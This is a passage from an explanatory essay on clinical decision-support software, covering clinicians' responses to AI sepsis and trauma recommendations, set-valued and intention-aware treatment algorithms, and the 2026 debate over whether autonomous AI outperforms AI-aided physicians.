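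Hospitals need some way to notice careless prescribing. Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians' Performance Be Assessed*, recommends that physicians who use these systems be judged in relative terms. This makes sense because if every doctor overrides an alert, the problem is more likely to be the alert than the doctors, while one doctor who overrides it far more than colleagues with similar patients deserves a closer look. The patients need to be similar, as the painkiller warnings in rheumatology show. Somebody also needs the authority to remove a bad alert. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, specialty committees decide on requests for new alerts and receive requests to change or retire old ones.

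Doctors sometimes depart from a guideline because they misjudge the case, and neither a default nor a menu of reasons will help much with that. Mohan, Chang and Fischhoff (2026) tested training instead in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*. They randomised 800 emergency physicians to usual education or a video game about deciding which injured older adults to transfer to a trauma centre. According to Joseph's *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, 94% of these physicians had already completed the standard trauma course, but the typical one saw only two severely injured older patients a year. Physicians who played the game failed to transfer 49% of severely injured older patients, compared with 57% in the control group, and they did not transfer more patients unnecessarily.

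Deaths and readmissions did not improve, although the trial was too small to detect a change of the size that was likely. The game's effect was strongest in the first 30 days after physicians played it. Joseph sees the game as an investment in doctors' judgement, whereas a nudge only manages them. That is partly fair, but the game trained physicians to agree with the guideline, and the researchers scored them on whether they did.

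## Tools that inform the clinician's decision

A hospital can also leave the decision with the doctor and change what the doctor sees before deciding. The side-by-side apixaban screen, which showed estimates of stroke and bleeding and had no pre-filled order, worked this way. Researchers have tried several such designs on clinicians. Others have worked out mathematically what software should recommend to a person who may know things missing from the record.

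### Clinicians and the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a method that uses past sequences of decisions to estimate which action in each situation leads to the best final result. The program sorts patients into 750 states by vital signs, laboratory results and other data. For each four-hour period, it chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each.

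In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the program from the records of 18,143 patients and showed it to 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or maintain fluids and vasopressors for four real patients. They had no AI help for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart also showed which measurements had most influenced how the program classified the patient. For the fourth, the screen ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each. The researchers looked for moments when the program's recommendation differed from what clinicians had usually done.

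The clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements, but they did not follow it more often. They made the same choice as the program about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the higher ratings, and 24 decisions per version may have been too few to detect a modest effect on choices.

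Individual responses varied widely around the average. Seven of the 24 ignored the program in every decision, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either deferred to it completely or overruled it completely, depending on how sure they felt. The other twelve did what the researchers called negotiating. They made 36 decisions with the program, of which 18 were unaffected by it and 6 followed it entirely. In the rest, they took only some of the advice. One was about to start vasopressors as recommended, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give a little fluid too. Another agreed that the patient needed fluid and was glad to let the program choose the amount, as "one less decision" to make. A third would have given fluid first and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if nothing improved.

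Decisions like these are hard to count in an override rate. They also create a technical problem, because the program estimates the value of each action by assuming that later actions will follow its policy too. A doctor who gives the fluid now and postpones the vasopressor is following a plan whose results nobody has estimated, and which could be better or worse than the program's.

Clinicians had some good reasons for rejecting advice. Eleven said they would next gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The program did not have the results of such tests. Clinicians also found some of the recommended doses absurdly small. One said that 75 mL over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". These doses came from a fault in the design. The developers had grouped past treatment into levels with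 similar numbers of cases, and because most four-hour periods involved little fluid, some levels were very small.

Other reasons were weaker. Eight clinicians expected the program to repeat the sepsis guidelines and became suspicious when it didn't. One objected, "We never jump straight to vasopressors", although Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that giving them early can help. Five clinicians, mostly experienced ones, judged the program against their own habits. If doctors trust software only when it agrees with them or with the guideline, it can reassure them but hardly improve what they do.

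The explanations also made the cases seem harder. Clinicians rated the difficulty about one point higher with the ranked treatments than with no AI. One who ignored the advice said it had still made them think about vasopressors, when they would otherwise have given fluid without further thought. Whether the extra thought is worth the effort depends on how often it leads to a better decision, which this study could not measure because nobody knew the right treatment for any of the four patients.

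### Recommendations compared with information alone

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a later experiment in which the correct answers were known. They studied the treatment of badly injured children, where a team may have minutes to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They first surveyed 19 physicians about what a screen should show, and 17 wanted it to name the recommended treatment. In later interviews, one doctor explained why a risk level alone was not enough: "is it recommended, or is it not?"

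In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems each worked through 12 cases based on real children. For each case, a voice spent about a minute and a half reporting the ambulance crew's account and then the examination findings. Participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after the report ended. Three cases had no AI. In another three, a screen collected the facts as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the report had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes, and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

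Participants were more likely to decide correctly with information and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone gave a smaller improvement that could easily have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). Neither kind of support slowed people down. The direct comparison between the two kinds was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment does not establish that adding a recommendation to the information helps. Still, the results favour explicit recommendations and count against the view that good decision support should only provide facts.

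The timing of the answers makes the result harder to interpret. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct.

| Support | Answer settled during the report | Answer settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The recommendation appeared only when the report ended, yet answers that participants settled before then were also more accurate in that condition. Part of the reason is that when people changed a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, their answer was counted with the later ones instead of the early ones. But this was uncommon. Correct recommendations appeared in time for 203 decisions, and participants switched from the wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of them. In 51, they had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it. There was also no detectable difference in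 accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47). If the advice itself produced the whole improvement, correct advice should have helped noticeably more. Participants may have paid closer attention because they expected their answers to be checked against a recommendation, or some of the improvement may have been luck.

The experiment's answer key also has a weakness. Two physicians reviewed each chart to decide whether the child had needed blood, but for brain surgery the "correct" answer was whether the child had received it, so for those decisions the experiment measured agreement with the original surgeons.

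Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that recommendations help by contradicting people. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings. A neat display of the facts does little to make a doctor reconsider an early guess, but a recommendation that contradicts the guess may do so. One emergency physician found this useful even when the AI was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". On this account, the recommendation supports the doctor's judgement, so whether a tool treats doctors as executors depends less on whether it names an action than on what they have to do to refuse it.

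Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations, and 18 said they had considered them. A surgical trainee thought it would be frightening to go against the AI in a real emergency, assuming its training reflected the best standard of care. Others feared legal trouble for doing so. An online experiment doesn't create these pressures, so doctors in practice might follow recommendations, including wrong ones, more often than these participants did.

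### Unusual features and the actions of peers

Software can also point out something unusual about the patient, or show what other doctors did, without ranking treatments. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) calls each such item a reasoning cue and studies eight of them for sepsis. The study's software searched an American hospital's records for the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. From these it could show which features made the patient unusual, how often doctors had chosen each treatment, and whether patients who got one treatment had done better than the rest. It could also recommend a plan.

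The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Then 25 fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, thought aloud about four complicated patients. Each fellow had the AI for three patients, with a different combination of cues each time, and no AI for the fourth.

Merely mentioning a treatment had a strong effect. One patient was having more trouble getting oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every version of his AI screen mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid through the kidneys. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics and 9 gave them. Of the 6 who had no AI, 1 considered them. Listing options can therefore change treatment even without a recommendation, which supports the earlier point that no screen layout is neutral.

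Pointing out an unusual feature had a different effect. For a woman with low blood pressure, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no valve problem. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag spent extra time on this contradiction, decided that the old disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre, though her actual doctors had. The flag led to bolder treatment, despite being a reason for caution, because it made the fellows investigate. The software also listed the features that the patient shared with similar patients, but this seems to have influenced nobody.

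Information about peers made some fellows abandon their plans. One was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, but selected that combination on the screen and found that "pretty much nobody did that". The fellow then looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. For a woman in her eighties, many fellows hesitated between fluid and vasopressors, and all of those who saw that most doctors had not given vasopressors to similar patients chose fluid. Her own doctors had given her diuretics, and the case summary warned that fluid might put her on a ventilator. Nobody can tell from the record who was right, but the case shows that information about peers can act as a recommendation without evidence that the popular treatment is better. An intensive care doctor in the 2023 study, who was "highly suspect of what other people do", had objected to this kind of display.

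A more serious problem with comparing outcomes among similar patients is that doctors choose treatments partly by how a patient looks, which is mostly missing from the data. For two of the four patients, the software showed that similar patients who got neither fluid nor vasopressors had done best. Many fellows rejected this, and they were probably right to be suspicious. Doctors withhold these treatments from patients who look as though they are recovering, and those patients would do well whether or not withholding treatment helped them. Some fellows asked for this "true data" because it seemed more concrete than a recommendation, but an average over 100 real patients can mislead in the same way as a model.

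Where a guideline already settled the matter, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspected sepsis, the doctors wanted the software to confirm the guideline and not interrupt them otherwise. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give or which treatment to withdraw first as a patient recovers. One physician described a specialised unit as "an evidence-free zone". This division resembles Kienle and Kiene's, which leaves routine cases to rules and complex ones to judgement. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors find helpful, but did not measure whether any cue led to better decisions.

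### Showing every treatment that is nearly as good

In the 2023 study, the AI Clinician often gave several actions similar estimated values. A screen that shows only the top one makes a narrow preference look like a clear answer. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that returns all the nearly equivalent actions as a set. The paper argues that such programs usually aim only at survival because it is easy to measure. Two doses that give the same chance of survival may differ in side effects, cost or how well they suit the patient's preferences, and the clinician and patient can choose between them on those grounds.

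The difficulty is to define "nearly equivalent" when more decisions will follow. Let *V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) be the expected result for a patient in state *s* if every decision from now on is the best available. Let ζ be the fraction of this result that the designers are willing to give up in exchange for choice, such as 0.05. Finally, let *Q*<sub>set</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the expected result of taking action *a* now if the clinician afterwards always picks the worst action that the tool permits. The tool then permits every action for which

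*Q*<sub>set</sub>(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − ζ) *V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*).

Suppose that dose A gives an 80% chance of survival and dose B gives 77%, provided that all later decisions are the best ones. With ζ at 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 80, or 76%. A simpler rule that compared these figures with the threshold would permit both doses. But suppose the worst choice the tool would permit tomorrow would cut the remaining chance of survival by a twentieth. The worst result is then 76% after dose A and about 73% after dose B, so the tool shows only dose A. In effect, the designers allow a fixed total loss from imperfect choices, and in this example tomorrow's options could account for all of it, so only the best dose is permitted today.

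The threshold is a percentage of the patient's own best result because a fixed margin would disadvantage sicker patients. Giving up five percentage points matters much more to someone whose best chance is 20% than to someone whose best chance is 90%.

Tang and colleagues proved that as long as a clinician always chooses from the permitted set, any choices they make give an expected result of at least (1 − ζ) times the best possible. The proof works backwards from the last decision. If all the later sets meet the guarantee, the best action at the current step must also meet the threshold, so there is always at least one action to show. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that patients never return to an earlier state. If patients can return, a set satisfying the rule may not exist.

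The team then applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis, where neither condition held, because patients could return to earlier states and the program counted a death as −100 and survival as +100. The guarantee therefore did not cover the application doctors would care about, although the researchers suggest that including time in the description of each state would solve the first problem. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one permitted action. Two statistical methods estimated the value of choosing among the permitted actions at 3% and 8% below that of the best single-action policy. Both methods estimate the results of treatments from records of patients who were mostly treated differently, which is notoriously unreliable.

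Many of the sets made sense to the critical care physician on the team because they grouped similar amounts of fluid or similar doses of vasopressor. Sicker patients had fewer permitted options than healthier ones, as one would hope. But the program treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers suggested that some patients are so ill that their outcome is the same with maximum treatment or none. Another explanation is that the records can't separate the effect of heavy treatment from the severity of the illness that prompted it. A doctor who saw maximum treatment and no treatment listed as equivalent would have good reason to doubt the other options on the list.

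A set of permitted treatments limits the damage a doctor can do and leaves room for the patient's values. It helps less when the doctor has noticed something important that isn't in the record. If the best treatment lies outside the set because the patient's black stools weren't recorded, the doctor still has to override the tool.

### Using the doctor's intention

An invented example shows how much an unrecorded fact can matter. A hundred patients have identical records. Sixty are robust and forty are frail, but their records don't include frailty. A drug gives the robust patients a 90% chance of survival and the frail ones 50%. Without the drug, both groups have a 70% chance.

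If everyone gets the drug, 54 robust and 20 frail patients survive, for a total of 74. If nobody gets it, 70 survive. Software that has only the record cannot tell robust patients from frail ones, so its best option is to treat them all.

Now suppose a doctor meets the patients and intends to withhold the drug from 40 who seem frail. Of these, 30 are frail and 10 are robust. The table shows how many patients in each group would survive.

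| What the doctor intends | Patients | Survivors if all get the drug | Survivors if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 50 robust, 10 frail | 50 | 42 |
| Withhold it | 10 robust, 30 frail | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 70 |

Following her intentions saves 50 + 28 = 78 patients. She does better than the best rule based on the record even though she makes the wrong choice for 20 patients, flagging 10 robust ones and missing 10 frail ones. If she flags *f* frail patients and *r* robust ones, the number of survivors is 74 + 0.2(*f* − *r*), so her flags help only if more of them are right than wrong. If a doctor picked 40 patients at random, she would flag about 16 frail and 24 robust, and about 72 would survive. Meeting the patients therefore helps only if the doctor notices something that predicts who will do badly on the drug.

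*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) turned this idea into a general method. The doctor enters the treatment she intends before seeing any advice, and the software uses her choice as one more fact about the patient. Let *L* be the patient's record, *A* the treatment the doctor intends, and *Y*<sup>*a*</sup> the outcome if the patient receives treatment *a*. An ordinary algorithm chooses the *a* with the highest expected *Y*<sup>*a*</sup> given *L*, while this one uses the expected *Y*<sup>*a*</sup> given both *L* and *A*.

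The main result is that, for every kind of record, the second rule does at least as well on average as the first. Among patients who share a record, the second rule can choose separately for those the doctor would treat and those she would not, and it can still choose the same treatment for both groups, as the first rule must. It also does at least as well as the doctor on her own, because it can always choose what she intends.

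Learning this rule is harder, because it requires knowing how the 40 flagged patients would do on the drug, and in ordinary practice the doctor withholds it from all of them. Two sources together give the answer. A randomised trial in the same kind of patient shows that 74 in 100 survive if everyone takes the drug. Records of the doctor's ordinary practice show that she treats the other 60 patients, of whom 50 survive. The 40 flagged patients must therefore account for the remaining 24 survivors in the trial, so 60% of them would survive on the drug. The records show that 70% survive without it, so she is right to withhold it.

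Ordinary practice saves 78 patients, while treating everyone saves 74. The two policies differ only for the flagged patients, so withholding the drug must be better for that group.

The method can give the doctor three kinds of instruction, depending on the patient's record. The first is to do what the algorithm recommends whatever she thinks, which is right when her intentions carry no useful information. The second is to do what she intends, as in the example. The third is to do the opposite, which would be right if she had the signs of frailty backwards and flagged 50 robust patients and 10 frail ones. Stensrud and colleagues compare this with Ignaz Semmelweis's nineteenth-century discovery that, in their account, women whom doctors sent to the elite teaching hospital were dying of infections that the doctors carried from autopsies. They think a hospital could detect harmful customs by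 searching its data for "do the opposite" results.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Patients like this one must sometimes receive each treatment.
- Somebody must know the average result of each treatment for patients with this record, from a trial or from some other method that allows for unrecorded facts.
- If the figures come from a trial and from ordinary practice, the two must cover the same kind of patient.
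- The doctor's stated intention must match what she would really have done, and future doctors must form their intentions in the same way as those in the data.

The last assumption is the most fragile. A doctor who knows that the software will follow her may start flagging patients more freely. If she still flags 30 frail patients but now also flags 30 robust ones, the benefit disappears and 74 survive. Doctors also differ in whom they flag. If the rule learned from this doctor were applied to a colleague who flags 15 frail and 25 robust patients, 72 would survive, two fewer than if the software ignored the colleague. Hospitals would probably have to learn a separate rule for each group of similar doctors, with less data for each.

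In ordinary machine-learning studies, researchers often assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If that is true, the doctor knows nothing useful beyond the record, so the doctor's intention adds nothing and the two rules are identical. A doctor who claims to know more is therefore disputing the assumption on which the recommendation rests, and data of the kind in the example can show whether the doctor is right.

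The team tried the method on 13,011 patients at 48 British hospitals, asking whether doctors should admit each of them to intensive care within four hours. They had no trial to draw on, so they used the number of occupied beds, since doctors admit fewer patients when the unit is full. They assumed that a full unit affects survival in no other way. In practice, 86% of patients survived for seven days. The estimated rate was 93% for the ordinary algorithm and 97% for the one that also used the doctor's decision. But the confidence intervals ran from 40% to 100% and from 77% to 100%, so they do not show that either rule would beat current practice. The assumption about beds is also questionable, because a crowded unit may give worse care to all its patients.

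This method is hard to place in a single model of the doctor. It treats the doctor's judgement as valuable and can measure that value. Yet in its strict form, the doctor gives an opinion and then carries out whatever the software returns, even if it is the opposite of what she wanted. Stensrud and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which the screen shows the best action for each possible intention and the doctor decides. This version loses the guarantee, because she may not decide better after reading the screen.

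### Advice that doctors follow only sometimes

If the doctor makes the final decision, the software's recommendation matters only through its effect on her decision. In the invented example, the best rule that anyone could derive from the record for software acting alone is to treat everyone. Suppose the screen recommends the drug for all 100 patients, and the doctor, who would have saved 78 by herself, follows the recommendation in a random half of the cases where she would have withheld the drug. She now withholds it from 15 frail and 5 robust patients, and 76 survive, two fewer than if she had decided alone.

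Suppose instead that she defers to the software mostly when she is unsure, and that she is usually unsure when she is wrong. She drops 8 of her 10 mistaken flags and only 3 of her 30 correct ones. Then 79 patients survive, more than with either her or the software alone. Whether the advice helps or harms therefore depends on which patients she follows it for.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) analysed the general form of this problem in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They assume that a recommendation can move a person towards the recommended action but never away from it. In each case, a person therefore either complies or does what they would have done without the recommendation. The best recommendations minimise the sum of the loss from the recommended action where people comply and the loss from people's own decisions where they don't. A rule designed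 for direct use instead minimises the loss from the recommended action across all cases, including those where nobody will follow it. The two approaches give the same recommendations if people always comply and the software's choice is never worse than theirs, and otherwise only by chance.

Decision-support software should sometimes recommend nothing. If doctors usually judge a certain kind of patient well, advice about those patients may only distract them. The software helps most where doctors tend to be wrong and are willing to change their minds. To find those cases, its designers need to study doctors' mistakes as well as patients' outcomes.

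McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. An applicant's suitability depended on the job and the applicant's personality type, but only the participant knew the job and only the algorithm had the personality type. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it made better decisions than people without help and better decisions than any algorithm alone. They also did better than participants whose algorithm recommended its own best guess.

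Participants in the game could tell when they were uncertain because they knew exactly how job and personality determined the answer, but doctors often can't tell. The three clinicians who deferred to the AI Clinician when unsure and overruled it when confident fit the assumption well, but seven others ignored it throughout. When participants in the trauma experiment had a wrong answer and received a correct recommendation, they kept their answer more than three times as often as they changed it. If doctors are confident in the cases they get wrong, selective compliance leaves those mistakes uncorrected.

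To measure how doctors respond to recommendations, a hospital needs data on what they decide when no recommendation appears, as well as on their overrides. The kidney injury trial described earlier collected the first kind of data from its control group.

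## The 2026 argument for AI that decides without a doctor

McLaughlin and Spiess asked what software should recommend to a person who will follow its advice only some of the time. A hospital could also use autonomous AI, whose clinical decisions take effect without a clinician approving each one. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion article in favour of autonomous AI, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Critics trace the technician-executor model to a 2016 essay that Emanuel also co-wrote.

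### The argument in JAMA

Emanuel and colleagues argue as follows:

- Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already match or beat licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.
- The gap will probably widen, because the models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill.
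- Where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who can correct the AI makes results worse.
- AI alone is therefore likely to give the best care at these tasks, and will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Most of the disagreement is about whether doctors make the AI's decisions worse. If they don't, a hospital can accept that AI is the better diagnostician and still keep a doctor to catch its mistakes. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want AI in this kind of supporting role. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

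Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives algorithm aversion as one reason a doctor's corrections would do harm. This is the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to the article, it appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The article also draws a comparison with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person working with a program could beat a program alone, but by 2017 the programs were better without help. However, a medical program has only what somebody has recorded or told it, unlike a chess program, which has the whole position.

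The article exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). This is surprising because in 2016 Obermeyer and Emanuel expected machine learning to take over much of radiologists' work within years, and diagnosis to take longer. They were roughly right about diagnosis but wrong about radiology, where they were most confident. That's some reason to be wary of a date like 2030, though not of the general direction.

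Some of the authors stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The article also describes Baker-Butler as Emanuel's research assistant and criticizes JAMA's press release for calling the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study".

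The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that journals should publish rebuttals from people without such interests. The authors' financial interests are a good reason to look closely at the studies they cite, but don't show that the argument is wrong.

### What would be left for a doctor to do

If the technician-executor model is right about some task, letting a doctor depart from the advice risks harm, and there seems to be little reason for a doctor to carry out the advice unless the work needs a doctor's hands or presence. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the software could send the apixaban order straight to the pharmacy. The man with possible sepsis and heart failure would still need somebody to put in a line and hang the fluid, but a nurse usually does that.

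Medical Economics lists surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and interventional radiology as physical work that robots cannot yet do on their own. Personal work is harder to define. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Wachter stresses the work of telling patients that their outlook is bad and helping them make the right choice. Prasad doubts that this work justifies keeping doctors as they are now. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week talking about end-of-life care, and points out that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have many of those conversations.

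He is probably right about comfort. But whoever helps a patient choose has to understand the options, and the patient's answer may change the treatment. If the woman with atrial fibrillation explains that she fears a stroke far more than a bleed, her preference becomes part of the decision. Either the AI has to hold that conversation itself, or the person who does must be able to change what the AI orders.

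Emanuel also wants to keep some skilled doctors in reserve. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI when a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers offline. Doctors who had spent ten years only carrying out the software's recommendations would be poorly prepared to do this.

### Studies that compare AI with doctors

The 2026 argument rests on a review of research published since January 2024. Its best evidence on taking a history comes from 159 simulated consultations testing AMIE, a conversational system from Google. Physicians who judged the conversations approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. The evidence on diagnosis includes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct answer first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians,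 tested on 302 of the same cases, did so 15.9% of the time.

For chronic disease, they cite Nayak and colleagues' smart speaker trial in people with type 2 diabetes. The trial is weak support because fixed rules, not the AI, set the insulin doses.

The authors also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates. This is fair, since the models have improved a lot. But a trial the authors rely on to show that doctors make AI perform worse used GPT-4, which is also long out of date.

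Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a stronger comparison in *Science* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the notes available at several points in the care of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. With only the triage notes, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of the patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* Doctors who looked at the lists of diagnoses could not tell which lists the model had written.

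The model was right about 51 patients, and the better of the two doctors was right about 42. That nine-patient gap could be partly luck. The model's lead was much larger in another of the study's six experiments, on what to do next for a patient, where it scored 89% and physicians scored 34%.

The emergency records were unedited, which makes them better evidence than tidy written cases. TechSpot's *A Harvard study shows AI model can outperform physicians in emergency room* describes one patient with a blood clot in the lung who got worse after first improving. The doctors suspected that the drug was failing, while the model flagged a possible history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and was right. But people had gathered everything in the notes, and the physicians in the comparison also worked from text alone. Because they could not look at the patient or ask another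 question, the test removed the main advantage a doctor might have.

In Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, both the AI and the physicians could ask for more information. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play several doctors who propose questions, order tests and challenge one another. It starts with a short description of the patient and requests each further finding. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests it ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

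These differences are huge, and the physicians had reference materials. In the earlier Microsoft study that the JAMA article cites, the system was right about four times as often as the physicians, but they had no books, colleagues or internet. Still, hospitals normally send patients like those in the hard cases to specialists or teams, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* notes that no specialists took part. It also reports that GPT-5, an ordinary model, got 78.9% of the hard cases right with a short prompt, so most of the lead came from the underlying model rather than from Microsoft's arrangement of it.

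According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the emergency cases came from records of patients who were admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which leaves out the many people whom emergency doctors examine and send home. When a record did not contain the answer to a question, the program playing the patient could make one up. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13 (18%). If errors are as common in the other records, some of the answers marked wrong, on both sides, were right.

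### Doctors who have the AI to help them

Brodeur and colleagues tested their model by itself, and the figures from Microsoft's study are for doctors working without its system. Neither comparison can show whether a doctor working with the AI would have done better or worse than the AI alone.

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases based on real patients and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored 92%.

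| Study | Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Brodeur, 2026 | 76 emergency patients, at triage | 50% and 55% | Not tested | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 304 very hard published cases | 36% | Not reported | 83% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 325 emergency cases | 47% | Not reported | 80% |

The scores measure different things, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

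Goh's result contradicts the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes this point, but adds that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced AI system before. The physicians in Goh's trial had a chat window and could type anything or nothing into it, whereas GPT-4 on its own received the whole case and a carefully written prompt. The trial therefore shows that doctors can have access to a better diagnostician and hardly benefit, but it does not show what happens when a doctor receives the AI's finished answer and decides whether to change it.

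Doctors did better in a second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about how they would manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

For the general claim, Emanuel and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. This supports their claim, although most of the experiments were not about medicine. The meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, so a hospital that has to keep its doctors, for legal or other reasons, still has good reason to give them AI.

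They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. That finding is weaker than they need. It suggests that the doctor's time may be wasted, but adding a doctor harms patients only if the team does worse than AI alone.

Doctors also still rarely use AI to help with diagnosis. An AMA survey from March 2026 found that 81% of physicians use AI at work, mostly for tasks such as writing notes and finding research. Only 17% use it to help diagnose patients, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

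### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews every answer and can change it. The doctor changes 60 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 wrong ones, which leaves 900 − 60 + 30 = 870 right. The patients would have done better with the AI alone. If the doctor had changed only 10 right answers to wrong ones and corrected the same 30, the total would have been 920.

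Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor repairs. After the doctor's review, the share of right answers is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* > *as*, which is the same as

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. Here it is 9, so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The doctor who leaves 870 answers right corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 6.7% of the right ones, a ratio of 4.5. For the doctor who leaves 920 right, the ratio is 27.

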